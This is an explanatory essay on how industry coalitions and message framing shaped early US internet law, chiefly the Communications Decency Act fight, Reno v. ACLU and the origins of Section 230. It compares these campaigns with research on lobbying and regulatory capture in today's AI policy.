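# Industry coalitions and message framing in early internet law, compared with AI industry advocacy

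## How industry coalitions and message framing work

An industry coalition is a group of organisations, including companies from one industry, that campaign together on a single bill or issue. Such coalitions have taken part in the main American disputes over internet law since the mid-1990s. Online services, trade associations and civil liberties groups campaigned together over the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law against indecent material online; over Section 230, which protects online services from most lawsuits about what their users post; and over the privacy of personal data. Since 2023 AI companies have campaigned over safety rules, and some of their advocates cite the 1990s as a model. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what such campaigns can achieve in general, which political scientists have studied for decades with conflicting results.

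### Coalitions, campaigns and frames

Companies in an industry fund trade associations to represent them to government and the public, and they benefit partly from appearing to agree. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. One named industry consensus as by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to it. Others cautioned that the largest corporations may have more control over an association's decisions, in which case the apparent consensus reflects the views of only a few members. The political scientist Mark Smith concluded that even the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the most powerful business groups in the country, was largely unable to get what it wanted. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to the Chamber's breadth,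 since an issue that unites all of American business usually unites unions, consumer groups and environmentalists on the other side.

Coalitions reach beyond one industry, and their members often have different motives. In 1999 American telephone companies campaigned to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The companies paid for the entire effort. They asked consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans, which had the public's trust, to sign letters to Congress and appear at press conferences. Those groups agreed because they too thought the tax hurt the people they represented. Such alliances also limit what their members can say. When environmentalists and car manufacturers both supported cleaner petrol, they had to avoid arguments that would reopen their other disputes.

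A public affairs campaign tries to influence a government decision by persuading the press and the public as well as officials, through advertising, opinion pieces, commissioned research and letters from supporters. Such campaigns are less common than their visibility suggests. Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed lobbyists for 155 sides in policy disputes. Of these sides, 17 percent ran a public education or public relations campaign, while 81 percent were in personal contact with rank-and-file members of Congress or their staff. Of the sides that wanted to change the law, 22 percent ran public campaigns, compared with 8 percent of those defending it, since defenders can often just wait.

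These campaigns compete over the frame, a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations and remedies seem natural and others irrelevant. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* gives the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, in which a speaker selects some aspects of a situation and makes them salient, or prominent, to promote a particular account of the problem or its cause, a moral judgment, or a remedy. In the long American dispute between banks and credit unions, which are non-profit lenders that serve a defined membership, banks described credit unions as tax-exempt rivals that were taking their customers. This made it seem natural to tax credit unions or limit whom they could admit. Credit unions presented themselves as small home-town lenders that should be left room to grow. Their description repeatedly prevailed, and a bank lobbyist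 recalled that even newspaper editorial boards were unreceptive to the banks "because no one wants to tax mom and pop."

Laboratory experiments show that wording alone can change people's choices. In one, researchers told some subjects that 68 of every 100 lung cancer patients who had surgery, and 77 of every 100 who had radiation, were alive after a year. They told others that 32 of every 100 surgery patients and 23 of every 100 radiation patients had died. The odds were identical, yet many more people in the second group chose radiation. Unlike people following a policy debate, though, these subjects heard no opposing arguments.

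### Five tools that recur

Companies facing a new law have fairly few things they can ask for. One is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, usually in place of a law. An industry knows its own technology and can change its rules quickly, but it can also drop them. Voluntary rules can also shape later legislation. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that AI companies' safety pledges set the agenda for regulation. One thought that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which would require little change from them and oblige competitors to match them.

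A liability shield is a law that bars or limits lawsuits against a class of companies for a class of harms. Without one, an injured person can sue, a court decides whether the company is responsible, and the prospect of paying damages influences how companies behave. Under a complete shield, the judge dismisses a covered claim however strong the facts are. A conditional shield protects a company only while it meets some standard, and much of the argument over any given shield is about that condition.

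Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can forbid states from adding anything. Companies that ask for preemption generally want the second version, and they defend it with the patchwork frame, the argument that differing state laws are too costly or confusing for companies to follow. Opponents usually reply that preemption without a federal standard leaves no rule at all.

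That reply applies most strongly to a moratorium, a ban for a set time on passing or enforcing a kind of law. When Congress imposes one on the states, it is in effect temporary preemption. Supporters can present it as a pause for study, but the end date matters less if Congress keeps renewing it.

The last tool is a procedural one, attaching a small provision to a large bill that has to pass. Advocates use it because Congress passes few bills. A proposal to fund hearing tests for newborns circulated in Congress for a decade before lawmakers included it in an omnibus bill. The risk is that the larger bill fails. Opponents of the telephone tax won a House vote with only two members against, but the Senate ran out of time. They then tried to attach repeal to a Treasury spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. The method also makes votes weaker evidence of lawmakers' views,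 because a lawmaker who votes for a thousand-page bill has not necessarily formed a view on any particular provision.

### Whether lobbying and reframing change outcomes

Much of what people believe about lobbying comes from cases that became famous because something unusual happened. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner and colleagues randomly sampled organisations from federal lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and identified 214 sides and 2,221 active advocates across these issues. They then followed each issue for about four years.

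On roughly six issues in ten, policy had not changed by the end. Where it did change, the change was more often large than small. Money predicted little. The researchers compared the sides within each issue and asked how often the side with more of a given resource got its way:

| Resource | Side with more of it got its way | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies (such as committee chairs) | 56% | 55 |
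| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying expenditure | 52% | 64 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level government allies (such as the White House) | 45% | 31 |

None of these differs reliably from a coin toss. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to competition, in which a strong push on one side brings out opponents of similar strength, and to rich and poor groups often sharing a side. Resources may have some effect when one side has far more than the other. Policy changed on five of the twelve issues where the side wanting change had a large advantage in resources, and on one of the seven where the defenders did. That is too few issues to be strong evidence.

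Reframing was even rarer. By the following Congress, only four of the 98 issues had been reframed, three of them partially. One of those three was sales tax on internet purchases, where physical stores added an argument about fairness between retailers to a debate that had been about new taxes and lost revenue. Only the telephone tax was completely reframed, and lobbyists did not cause the change. The tax had seemed outdated, but after the economy weakened and the budget surplus disappeared, Congress did not want to lose the $5 billion a year it raised. Advocates rarely try to reframe an issue completely, because they have invested in their existing arguments, have partners to consult, and lose credibility with congressional staff if they change their arguments every year.

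Two features of the study's design limit how far these findings apply to early internet law. Most of the sampled issues were long-running, so existing policy already reflected earlier lobbying, and money may have helped create the status quo even if it rarely changes it. Baumgartner and colleagues also stress that they studied only reframing. They could not observe how issues were first framed, though they concluded that first frames tend to last. In the mid-1990s the internet was new to most lawmakers and its framing was not yet settled, so the best-known evidence that framing seldom works does not cover that situation.

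Others have drawn less reassuring conclusions from the same data. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that a 40 percent success rate is very high given how little gets done in Washington, and that patient, well-funded groups are best placed when a stalemate suddenly breaks. A reviewer for the libertarian Cato Institute accepted that money does not buy victory but noted that it buys a chance to compete, and that the problems of the poor hardly reach the agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tried to reconcile the book with Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of the most entrenched interest groups do affect which policies pass. On this account, total spending cancels out, but the preferences of a small top tier still affect policy.

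Newer research finds effects more often. In their review *How Lobbying Matters*, Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025) say that better data and methods for isolating cause have closed much of the gap between public suspicion and academic evidence over the past decade. They describe three ways lobbying works: lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, change policymakers' positions by supplying information, and mobilise citizens or build coalitions. These findings need not contradict the older result, because a lobbyist can change a legislator's mind and still not get the desired policy if the other side is changing minds too.

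### Research on AI policy

Work on AI has concentrated on regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, neither a bad law that industry had no hand in nor a good one that it lobbied for counts as capture. In January and February 2024, they interviewed 17 people, excluding anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Fifteen said industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The agenda-setting they described included warnings of an AI race with China and a supposed choice between safety and innovation, and two interviewees traced such arguments back to the techno-libertarian rhetoric of the 1990s. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think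 American AI policy was already captured. They named 14 different public goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to judge whether a policy is against the public interest.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of large international AI events for known methods of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good evidence that companies tried to exert influence, but weaker evidence that the attempts changed a law.

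Written comments to federal agencies look less one-sided than critics had supposed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments from companies, universities, charities and others on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and government, university and civil society commenters cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through written comments alone. Private meetings and dinners, which Wei's interviewees thought important, leave no such record.

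There is also an opposite worry, that regulation can itself increase industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI will turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the answer. The classic form of this argument predicts that large companies will welcome strict rules because the cost of complying keeps small competitors out. Only three of Wei's interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a single model costs a billion dollars.

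### Cause and agreement

When a coalition gets what it asked for, it may have caused the result, or lawmakers may have wanted the same thing all along. This uncertainty applies to every campaign from the 1990s to the present. *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (2025) cites many studies showing that interest groups give money to, and seek meetings with, policymakers who already share their views. About 40 percent of the advocates whom Baumgartner and colleagues counted were themselves government officials, working on the same team as outside groups. For such reasons, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a match between a rule and a group's wishes does not by itself establish capture, a position Tran and colleagues adopt.

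A coalition can influence a law without causing it to pass. It can give a willing sponsor draft text, witnesses and a count of likely votes, and the law may then pass sooner or in different words. If the sponsor announced the policy before the coalition formed, the sponsor more likely agreed with the coalition than was persuaded by it. If the statute contains the coalition's own wording, the coalition shaped at least the text. A lawmaker's reversal after a campaign is stronger evidence of influence, although an election or a recession can have the same effect. Defeats are also hard to interpret, because a coalition that loses may have prevented something it would have liked even less.

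### Four questions

Three questions help compare campaigns from different decades. The first is what the coalition asked for. Draft bills, letters and testimony are the best sources for this, because public statements can mislead. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The second is how the coalition described the issue, and which remedies that description drew attention away from. The third is what lawmakers enacted, what they gave up to pass it, and what a court later struck down.

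The fourth question, whether the predictions came true, is the hardest. A warning that a bill will drive companies out of a state can be tested only if the bill passes, so a warning that helps defeat the bill can never be shown wrong. Predictions by supporters of the bill that harm will follow without it can be tested only if it fails. Frames must be restated as predictions before anyone can check them. The 1990s parental empowerment frame, in which filtering tools in parents' hands protect children better than legal bans on content, implies that parents will install the filters and that the filters will work. The patchwork frame implies a prediction about what it costs a company to comply with many state laws, which researchers can try to measure.

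## The campaign against the Communications Decency Act, 1995 to 1997

The parental empowerment frame developed in response to the Communications Decency Act. In 1994 Senator James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska, proposed extending the federal law on obscene and harassing telephone calls to computer networks. The proposal failed along with the larger telecommunications bill that contained it. On February 1, 1995, Exon and the Republican Slade Gorton introduced a new bill under the name Communications Decency Act.

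### What the bill would have punished

The first version threatened a $100,000 fine or two years in prison for anyone who made, transmitted or made available "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, or indecent" material over a telecommunications device. The word "transmitted" mattered most to online services, because it covered companies that merely carried other people's messages. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a new civil liberties group in Washington, warned in *Senator Exon Introduces Online Indecency Legislation* (1995) that a service could be guilty over a private message between two consenting adults. Providers would have to screen everything they carried or shut down email and discussion forums.

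The word "indecent" caused the longer argument. American law distinguishes indecent material from obscene material, which is hard-core pornography without serious value and is not protected by the First Amendment. Indecent material is a much broader category that adults have a constitutional right to publish and see. For broadcasting, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined it as patently offensive descriptions of sexual or excretory activities or organs, judged by community standards. That included the "seven dirty words" that stations keep off daytime radio. Opponents said it could also include *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and advice on safe sex. The bill's supporters denied this, but nobody could say exactly what the word covered.

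A ban on making indecent material available to minors restricts adults more on a computer network than it does elsewhere. A company selling phone sex can ask for a credit card before it connects the call, but someone posting to a public discussion group cannot know who will read the message. In the Senate debate of June 14, 1995, Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin argued that adults would therefore have to write only what was fit for children (Congressional Record, 1995). They also would not know whose community standards applied. A Tennessee jury had convicted a California couple over their sexually explicit bulletin board, a computer that users dialled into to exchange files and messages. The jury applied the standards of Memphis, where someone had downloaded the material. Bill Burrington, the lobbyist for America Online (AOL), feared that an overzealous prosecutor would go after AOL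 because it was the most visible company.

Exon and his Republican co-sponsor, Senator Dan Coats of Indiana, replied that they were only applying an old rule to a new medium. In 1989 the Senate had voted 96 to 4 to keep indecent telephone services, known as dial-a-porn, away from minors, and the courts eventually accepted that law. But it covered commercial sellers, whereas Exon's bill covered anyone who typed a message. Producing telephone rules that judges would uphold had also taken about ten years of litigation, a delay the Justice Department cited when it advised Congress to study the problem before legislating.

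### How the opposition formed

The online services began to organise before Exon reintroduced his bill on February 1, 1995. In late 1994 Robert Butler, an outside lawyer for the online service Prodigy, invited representatives of AOL, CompuServe and the planned Microsoft Network to his firm's Washington office. The fullest account of the meeting is *truth, justice, and a little bit of sex chat*, a chapter of Kara Swisher's 1998 history of AOL. Burrington, who did not yet work for AOL, came from a trade association, the Interactive Services Association. He had earlier run the association for companies with 900 numbers, telephone lines that charge the caller. Those companies sold many things, he recalled, but "sex is all anyone thinks about." He warned the group that the public could come to see online services in the same way. AOL soon hired him, and on January 31, the day before he started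 there, he met the other services and CDT.

CDT then assembled the Interactive Working Group, a coalition of companies, press and library associations, and civil liberties groups. Twenty-eight organisations signed its letter of March 2 to Exon and the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. They included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), AOL, CompuServe, Apple, Time Warner, the American Library Association and the drug company SmithKline Beecham. The signatories asked the committee to keep Exon's bill out of the telecommunications reform then moving quickly through the Senate. As an alternative to a ban, they proposed technology that would let parents control what their children saw. They also objected to making services that only carried messages liable for other people's crimes, which was the companies' main commercial concern.

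Two weeks later Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, asked the group for options that would promote "parental empowerment and First Amendment values". In April he introduced a rival bill, which CDT reprinted with his statement in *Senator Leahy Introduces Alternative to Exon/Gorton Communications Decency Act* (1995). The bill would have told the Justice Department to study existing law and the tools available to parents. The coalition probably influenced Leahy's language, because CDT had been calling for parents to be "empowered" since early February. It is less likely to have changed his mind, because he had worked on electronic privacy law for nearly ten years and was one of the few senators who regularly used the internet.

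### Bargaining over the wording

Members of the coalition disagreed about whether to negotiate with Exon. By Swisher's account, CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another civil liberties group, preferred to let Congress pass a plainly unconstitutional bill and have the courts strike it down. Burrington thought AOL could not take that risk, because if the bill survived in court, the company might have to restructure much of its business.

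Exon's staff made use of the disagreement. Jerry Berman, the head of CDT, went to Exon's office with a letter opposing the bill, signed by dozens of organisations and companies. Chris McLean, the aide who had drafted the bill, ticked the names of companies that had already come in to negotiate, including AOL, Prodigy and CompuServe, which left only the civil liberties groups unticked. The story rests largely on Berman's recollection, and some details are doubtful. Swisher puts the meeting in February, but the letter that CDT published is dated March 2 and lacks Prodigy's signature.

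On March 23 the Commerce Committee added an amended version of the Communications Decency Act to the telecommunications bill, unanimously and with almost no debate. The amendment limited the liability of online services but left their users fully liable. Online businesses still joined civil liberties groups and the Clinton administration in criticising the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Antipornography campaigners were also unhappy. The lawyer Bruce Taylor, one of the campaigners, thought the industry had "hoodwinked" Exon, and he and his allies pressed for a stricter bill.

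| Version | Who was at risk | Protection for online services |
|---|---|---|
| Exon's bill, February 1995 | Users and services alike | Very little |
| Committee version, March 1995 | Users and publishers | Defences for services without editorial control over the content |
| Senate version, June 1995 | Anyone knowingly making indecent material available to minors | Defences for services with no control over the network concerned, or that took effective steps to restrict access |
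| Final law, February 1996 | Anyone knowingly sending indecent material to minors, or displaying patently offensive material where minors could see it | Protection for companies that provided access |

Most access providers could choose which newsgroups, or public discussion forums, to carry. In a June 1995 analysis, CDT asked whether that choice amounted to "control" under the Senate version. The Justice Department, by contrast, told Leahy that the defences would make it harder to prosecute services that knowingly profited from obscenity or child pornography.

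Critics said the negotiations gave Exon's bill a legitimacy it would otherwise have lacked. That may be true, but the size of the later Senate majority suggests the bill would have passed anyway, and the companies gained protection for access providers. Just before final passage, an antipornography writer reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996) called this protection a "political favor", which is good evidence that it was worth having, since the writer opposed the companies. The protection did not cover individuals who posted indecent material.

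### The blue binder and the parental alternative

Exon described the internet as a neighbourhood. He told the Senate that if someone were putting up lewd photographs on lampposts, people would call the police. This comparison made a criminal law seem the obvious remedy, but its supporters still had to convince senators that such material was online.

Donna Rice Hughes's antipornography group, Enough Is Enough, held a lunch on Capitol Hill at which guests received sealed folders of printed picture titles and bulletin board listings, chosen for their depravity, and opened them together on her cue. Afterwards a colleague helped Exon's staff find the pictures themselves, which the staff put in a blue binder. The lunch almost certainly took place on June 7, 1995. A CDT bulletin of June 6 announced it for the following day, and in the Congressional Record for June 9, Exon displays the binder and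 describes a demonstration he had seen "a few days ago". Swisher dates Hughes's preparations for the lunch to July 6, but that would be three weeks after the Senate voted.

The binder was effective partly because it left out the hard cases. Much of what shocked senators, including images of child abuse and bestiality, was already illegal, and the Justice Department was prosecuting people for distributing it online. Burrington thought opponents should have compiled their own binder of safe-sex and breast cancer pages that a prosecutor might call indecent. Leahy put a *New York Times Magazine* article by James Gleick into the Record. Gleick had searched for pornography and found dead links, slow downloads and a page titled "Femmes femmes femmes" that redirected him to the Louvre.

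The coalition presented the internet as something that families chose to bring into the home and could adjust to their own values. Leahy told senators that his parents had guided his reading as a boy, and that software now allowed parents to do the same online. Exon replied that parents would have to buy blocking software and watch their children constantly, while any child with basic computer skills could outperform a senator. He noted that EFF, which favoured parental control, also posted instructions for reaching blocked newsgroups. His claim about cost was weaker, because the major online services gave subscribers parental controls free of charge, although the software was crude enough to block "Essex" when told to block "sex".

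Much of the technology did not exist yet. On the evening of the Senate vote, Boutell (1995) posted a notice online, *Internet Parental Empowerment Group Formed*, for the software companies Microsoft, Netscape and Progressive Networks. The companies promised to develop a standard that would let parents block unsuitable material. They expected to report by the end of 1995 and to include the results in their products during 1996.

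AOL had a financial reason to prefer giving parents tools over taking on duties itself. It marketed itself as a wholesome community, but its members could open private chat rooms that no one monitored, and until late 1996 it charged by the hour. Chat took up about a quarter of members' time online. *Rolling Stone* estimated that sex chat brought in up to $7 million a month by the spring of 1996, assuming that half of all chat was sexual. Steve Case, AOL's chief executive, said the share was less than half. The company also secretly researched a paid adult channel during the debate but never launched one. Monitoring the private rooms would have required staff and reduced AOL's income, and the parental empowerment frame drew attention away from that option. The library associations and the ACLU made the same argument but had no such income to protect.

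### "Cyberporn" and the Rimm study

The most famous evidence about online pornography appeared after the Senate had voted. On June 26, 1995, Senator Charles Grassley, who was promoting a stricter bill, placed a *Time* cover story in the record of his speech (Congressional Record, *Cyberporn*, 1995). The story relied on a study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm reported surveying 917,410 sexually explicit items and found that 83.5 percent of the images in the newsgroups he examined were pornographic.

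Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University published a detailed rebuttal within days. Most of Rimm's items came from private adult bulletin boards, which customers paid to join, so they showed little about what a child might find on the open internet. The 83.5 percent figure applied only to a small set of newsgroups devoted to pictures. By Rimm's own numbers, the groups containing pornographic images accounted for less than half of one percent of internet traffic. *Time* acknowledged the criticisms in a follow-up article three weeks after the cover story.

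The article appeared after the vote, so it cannot explain the Senate's decision, but Rimm's numbers seem to have reached the Senate earlier. On June 14 Coats cited an unnamed study that found more than 450,000 pornographic files, accessed 6.4 million times in a year and "available to anyone with a modem". Both figures match Rimm's for commercial adult bulletin boards. If Rimm's study was Coats's source, he described the whole internet with figures from services that mostly required payment.

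### The Senate vote and the blackout

Opponents had gathered more than 35,000 signatures for Leahy's study in under a month. Business groups were divided. The Business Software Alliance and the Software Publishers Association supported Leahy, while Coats told the Senate that the Chamber of Commerce had endorsed his and Exon's amendment. The Senate adopted the amendment 84 to 16. The Record lists each senator by name, and EFF's *Constitutional Problems with the Communications Decency Amendment* gives the same count. Swisher's book and Bloomberg Businessweek's *Section 230 Was Supposed to Make the Internet a Better Place* incorrectly give the tally as 86 to 14.

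The margin probably overstates enthusiasm for the bill. Leahy recalled that some colleagues privately thought it unconstitutional but did not want to appear to vote for pornography, and told him to let the courts settle the matter. The Senate had also held no hearing on the subject before the vote. CDT (1995) reported that the first took place on July 24, more than five weeks later. The coalition's answer to Leahy, the Interactive Working Group's *Parental Empowerment, Child Protection, & Free Speech in Interactive Media* (1995), appeared the same day.

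The House was more receptive. Its Republican speaker, Newt Gingrich, called Exon's amendment a violation of free speech, and the House passed an alternative that became Section 230. Negotiators put both measures into the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on February 8, 1996. Over the next 48 hours, more than 1,500 websites, including Yahoo! and Netscape, turned their pages black in protest.

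### The lawsuit

The ACLU, EFF, Planned Parenthood and others sued in Philadelphia on the day Clinton signed the act. A second group, the Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition, filed suit there on February 26, and the court joined the cases the next day. CDT, AOL and the American Library Association coordinated the coalition's 35 members, who included book and newspaper publishers, advertisers, internet providers and civil liberties groups, according to its *Background on the Lawsuit*. More than 56,000 individual users also signed up. The case now included both companies that had bargained with Exon a year earlier and groups that had refused to.

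The Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition left the general free speech argument largely to the ACLU and concentrated on the technology. *The Internet Is Not A Television* sets out its reasoning. Courts had let the government restrict indecency in broadcasting because channels were scarce and because viewers could come across a programme without choosing it. The internet had no such scarcity, every user could publish cheaply, and people mostly saw what they had asked for. Parents could also install filters that applied their own standards, while a federal ban could not reach a website in Sweden. If the judges accepted this description, the internet would receive at least as much protection as books and newspapers, and the government would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

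Feingold had made most of the same points in the Senate but changed few votes. In court, the coalition could demonstrate them. CDT, with help from the telephone company Bell Atlantic and a local law firm, connected the courtroom to the internet so the judges could see how people found material and how filters blocked it. In June 1996 the three judges blocked enforcement of the indecency provisions, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

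### Reno v. ACLU

On June 26, 1997, the Supreme Court ruled for the challengers. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Act placed "an unacceptably heavy burden on protected speech", a phrase the Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition (1997) put on its home page. All nine justices agreed that the ban on displaying patently offensive material where minors might see it was unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have kept the law only for cases in which an adult knowingly sends indecent material exclusively to minors. The ban on obscene material was not at issue and survived.

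Stevens accepted most of the coalition's description of the internet. He found that the arguments for regulating broadcasting did not apply to it and that the terms "indecent" and "patently offensive" were too vague for a criminal law. Because speakers could not reliably check their readers' ages, the Act would also suppress much that adults had a right to say. He relied on the trial court's finding that a reasonably effective filtering method for parents would "soon be widely available", so the Court accepted the industry's promise of filters as an alternative to the law before most families had them.

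The ruling contradicted Exon, who had told the Senate he was very confident that his bill would withstand a constitutional challenge. It largely confirmed CDT's June 1995 analysis, which said that the Senate's failure to hold hearings or consider less restrictive measures would count against the law. Stevens noted the absence of hearings and detailed findings. Senator Joseph Biden, who voted against Exon's amendment, had predicted that litigation would last years, as it had with dial-a-porn, but it took about sixteen months. The most dramatic warning, that the Act would cripple the internet, was never tested, because the courts blocked the indecency provisions before anyone could see their effects.

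The industry coalition's effect on the result is hard to judge, because the ACLU had already sued and the Court's dial-a-porn rulings favoured the challengers whoever brought the case. The coalition mainly contributed facts, giving the judges a detailed account of the network and a working alternative to a ban. Much of that account reappears in Stevens's opinion.

### Parental tools in later rulings

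Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, and the ACLU sued again. The new law was narrower. It covered only commercial web pages, accepted a credit card check as a defence, and replaced "indecent" with "harmful to minors", the standard Burrington had asked Exon's staff to use three years earlier.

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the law by five votes to four, and filters were central to the decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a filter limits what a child receives without making adults prove their age. Filters could also block foreign pages, which an American criminal law might not reach. A commission set up by Congress had rated filters more effective than age checks. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent resembled Exon's argument. Filters already existed when Congress passed the law, he wrote, so they were part of the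 problem Congress was trying to solve. He added that they let some pornography through, blocked some harmless pages, cost money and depended on parents with the time and ability to supervise. The case went back to Philadelphia, where a judge struck the law down in 2007 after a trial. He found that filters blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. In 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal.

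The coalition's members did not want filters everywhere. When a 2000 law required libraries that received certain federal funds to install them, one of the members, the American Library Association, sued, partly because filters blocked lawful pages. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2003. Its position was consistent with the parental empowerment frame, which left the choice of filter to families, but the case showed how readily Congress could turn a voluntary tool into a legal requirement.

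In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. A trade association for the pornography industry had challenged the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state's power to keep such material from minors includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. The Court therefore applied a more lenient test than it had in 2004. Under that test, the existence of filters that would restrict less speech is no longer enough to defeat a law.

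The majority also considered what had changed since the earlier rulings. In 1999 about two in five American households had internet access, and most of them used a desktop or laptop computer. By 2025, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. At the hearing Justice Amy Coney Barrett said from her experience as a mother of seven that it was hard to keep filters working across phones, tablets and game consoles. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, said the Court should have applied the strict test from its earlier cases, although she thought Texas might be able to pass it.

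*Reno* remains good law. The majority distinguished it because the Communications Decency Act had effectively suppressed speech between adults, while the Texas law gives adults access once they verify their age. At least 21 other states had passed similar laws by the time of the ruling.

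## How Section 230 was written and passed, 1995 to 1996

Section 230 began as the House's answer to Senator Exon's bill, but it also came out of a dispute over libel. By the middle of 1995, two New York courts had ruled on whether an online service is responsible for a false and damaging message that someone else has posted. Together, the rulings suggested that a service was legally safer if it made no effort to remove offensive material, while Congress wanted services to make that effort.

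### Publishers, distributors and two libel suits

American libel law holds publishers and distributors to different standards. A newspaper is a publisher that chooses what to print, so it is as responsible for a reader's letter as the reader who wrote it. A bookshop, library or newsstand is a distributor, which is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that something it carried was defamatory. The distributor rule rests partly on the First Amendment. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for selling obscene books whether or not they had read them. The Court reasoned that such a law would lead booksellers to stock only the books they had inspected.

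In 1991 a federal court in New York applied these categories to an online service for the first time. CompuServe offered more than 150 forums, including one on journalism that carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville. The company behind a rival publication sued over items that called it a "new start-up scam" and claimed that its owner had been "bounced" from his last job. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* the judge classified CompuServe as a distributor, a kind of electronic library with little or no control over what it carried. Rumorville's publisher uploaded each issue directly, and subscribers could read it immediately, so CompuServe had no chance to check it. The plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known what was in the newsletter, so the judge dismissed the libel claim without a trial.

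An independent company had a contract to review, edit and delete the contents of CompuServe's journalism forum according to CompuServe's standards. The common summary that CompuServe won because it did not edit is nearly right, but it leaves out this arrangement. The court treated the arrangement as a reason to think CompuServe had less control, in an opinion that Seltzer reprints for law students in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*

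Prodigy, CompuServe's main competitor, marketed itself as the family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its investing bulletin board, Money Talk, wrote that a share offering handled by the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont was a "major criminal fraud". The firm, whose founder Jordan Belfort was later convicted of securities fraud, sued for $200 million. On May 24, 1995, Justice Stuart Ain (1995) ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher, because it had told the public that it controlled its bulletin boards and had exercised that control through written guidelines, software that screened for offensive language, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. Prodigy had once compared itself to a responsible newspaper. It argued that its members posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to read, and that it had long since stopped reviewing them by hand. Ain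 replied that Prodigy had produced no documents to prove the change.

Ain decided only that Prodigy was a publisher and that the leader of the Money Talk board had acted as its agent, so the ruling did not settle the lawsuit. As a state trial judge, he could not bind other courts.

Suppose a member of each service posts a message calling a broker a thief, and nobody at either company has seen it. Under the two rulings, the broker's claim against CompuServe fails, because CompuServe is a distributor that does not know about the message. Prodigy is a publisher, so the broker can sue it much as if it had written the message itself, even if it did not know about the message. If the broker complains to both companies and neither acts, most of the difference disappears, because CompuServe now knows. The rulings therefore differed mainly over messages that nobody at the company had noticed, which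 on a service of Prodigy's size meant nearly all of them. The obvious way for Prodigy to reduce its risk was to stop screening messages.

Ain had considered this objection. He thought that families would pay for a moderated service, and that a company that profited from moderation should accept the greater legal risk that came with it. Congress overrode the ruling less than nine months later, before anyone could find out whether he was right. Ain had noted that the Communications Decency Act, then pending in several versions, might displace his decision.

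Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who has written a history of Section 230, also argued in Senate subcommittee testimony that even the more lenient distributor rule discourages moderation, because a moderator who reads a message may give the company the knowledge that makes it liable (*The PACT Act and Section 230*, 2020). A law that simply treated Prodigy as a distributor, like CompuServe, would have left that problem in place.

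### From the bill to the House vote

Chris Cox, a Republican from Orange County, California, chaired the House Republican Policy Committee and built his own computers. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Portland, Oregon, hoped that technology companies would replace the jobs his state was losing in timber. The two agreed over lunch at the Capitol to look for issues so new that their parties had not yet taken sides. According to Cox (2022), in *Section 230*, the regulation of speech on the internet came up soon afterwards.

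Cox and Wyden's plan was still changing in late June. Eight days after the Senate adopted Exon's amendment, the Los Angeles Times' *Plan Would Let Parents Control Internet Access* (1995) reported that under the proposal the government would help people find blocking software. The bill they introduced on June 30 contained no such programme and instead removed legal risks for companies that might do the blocking.

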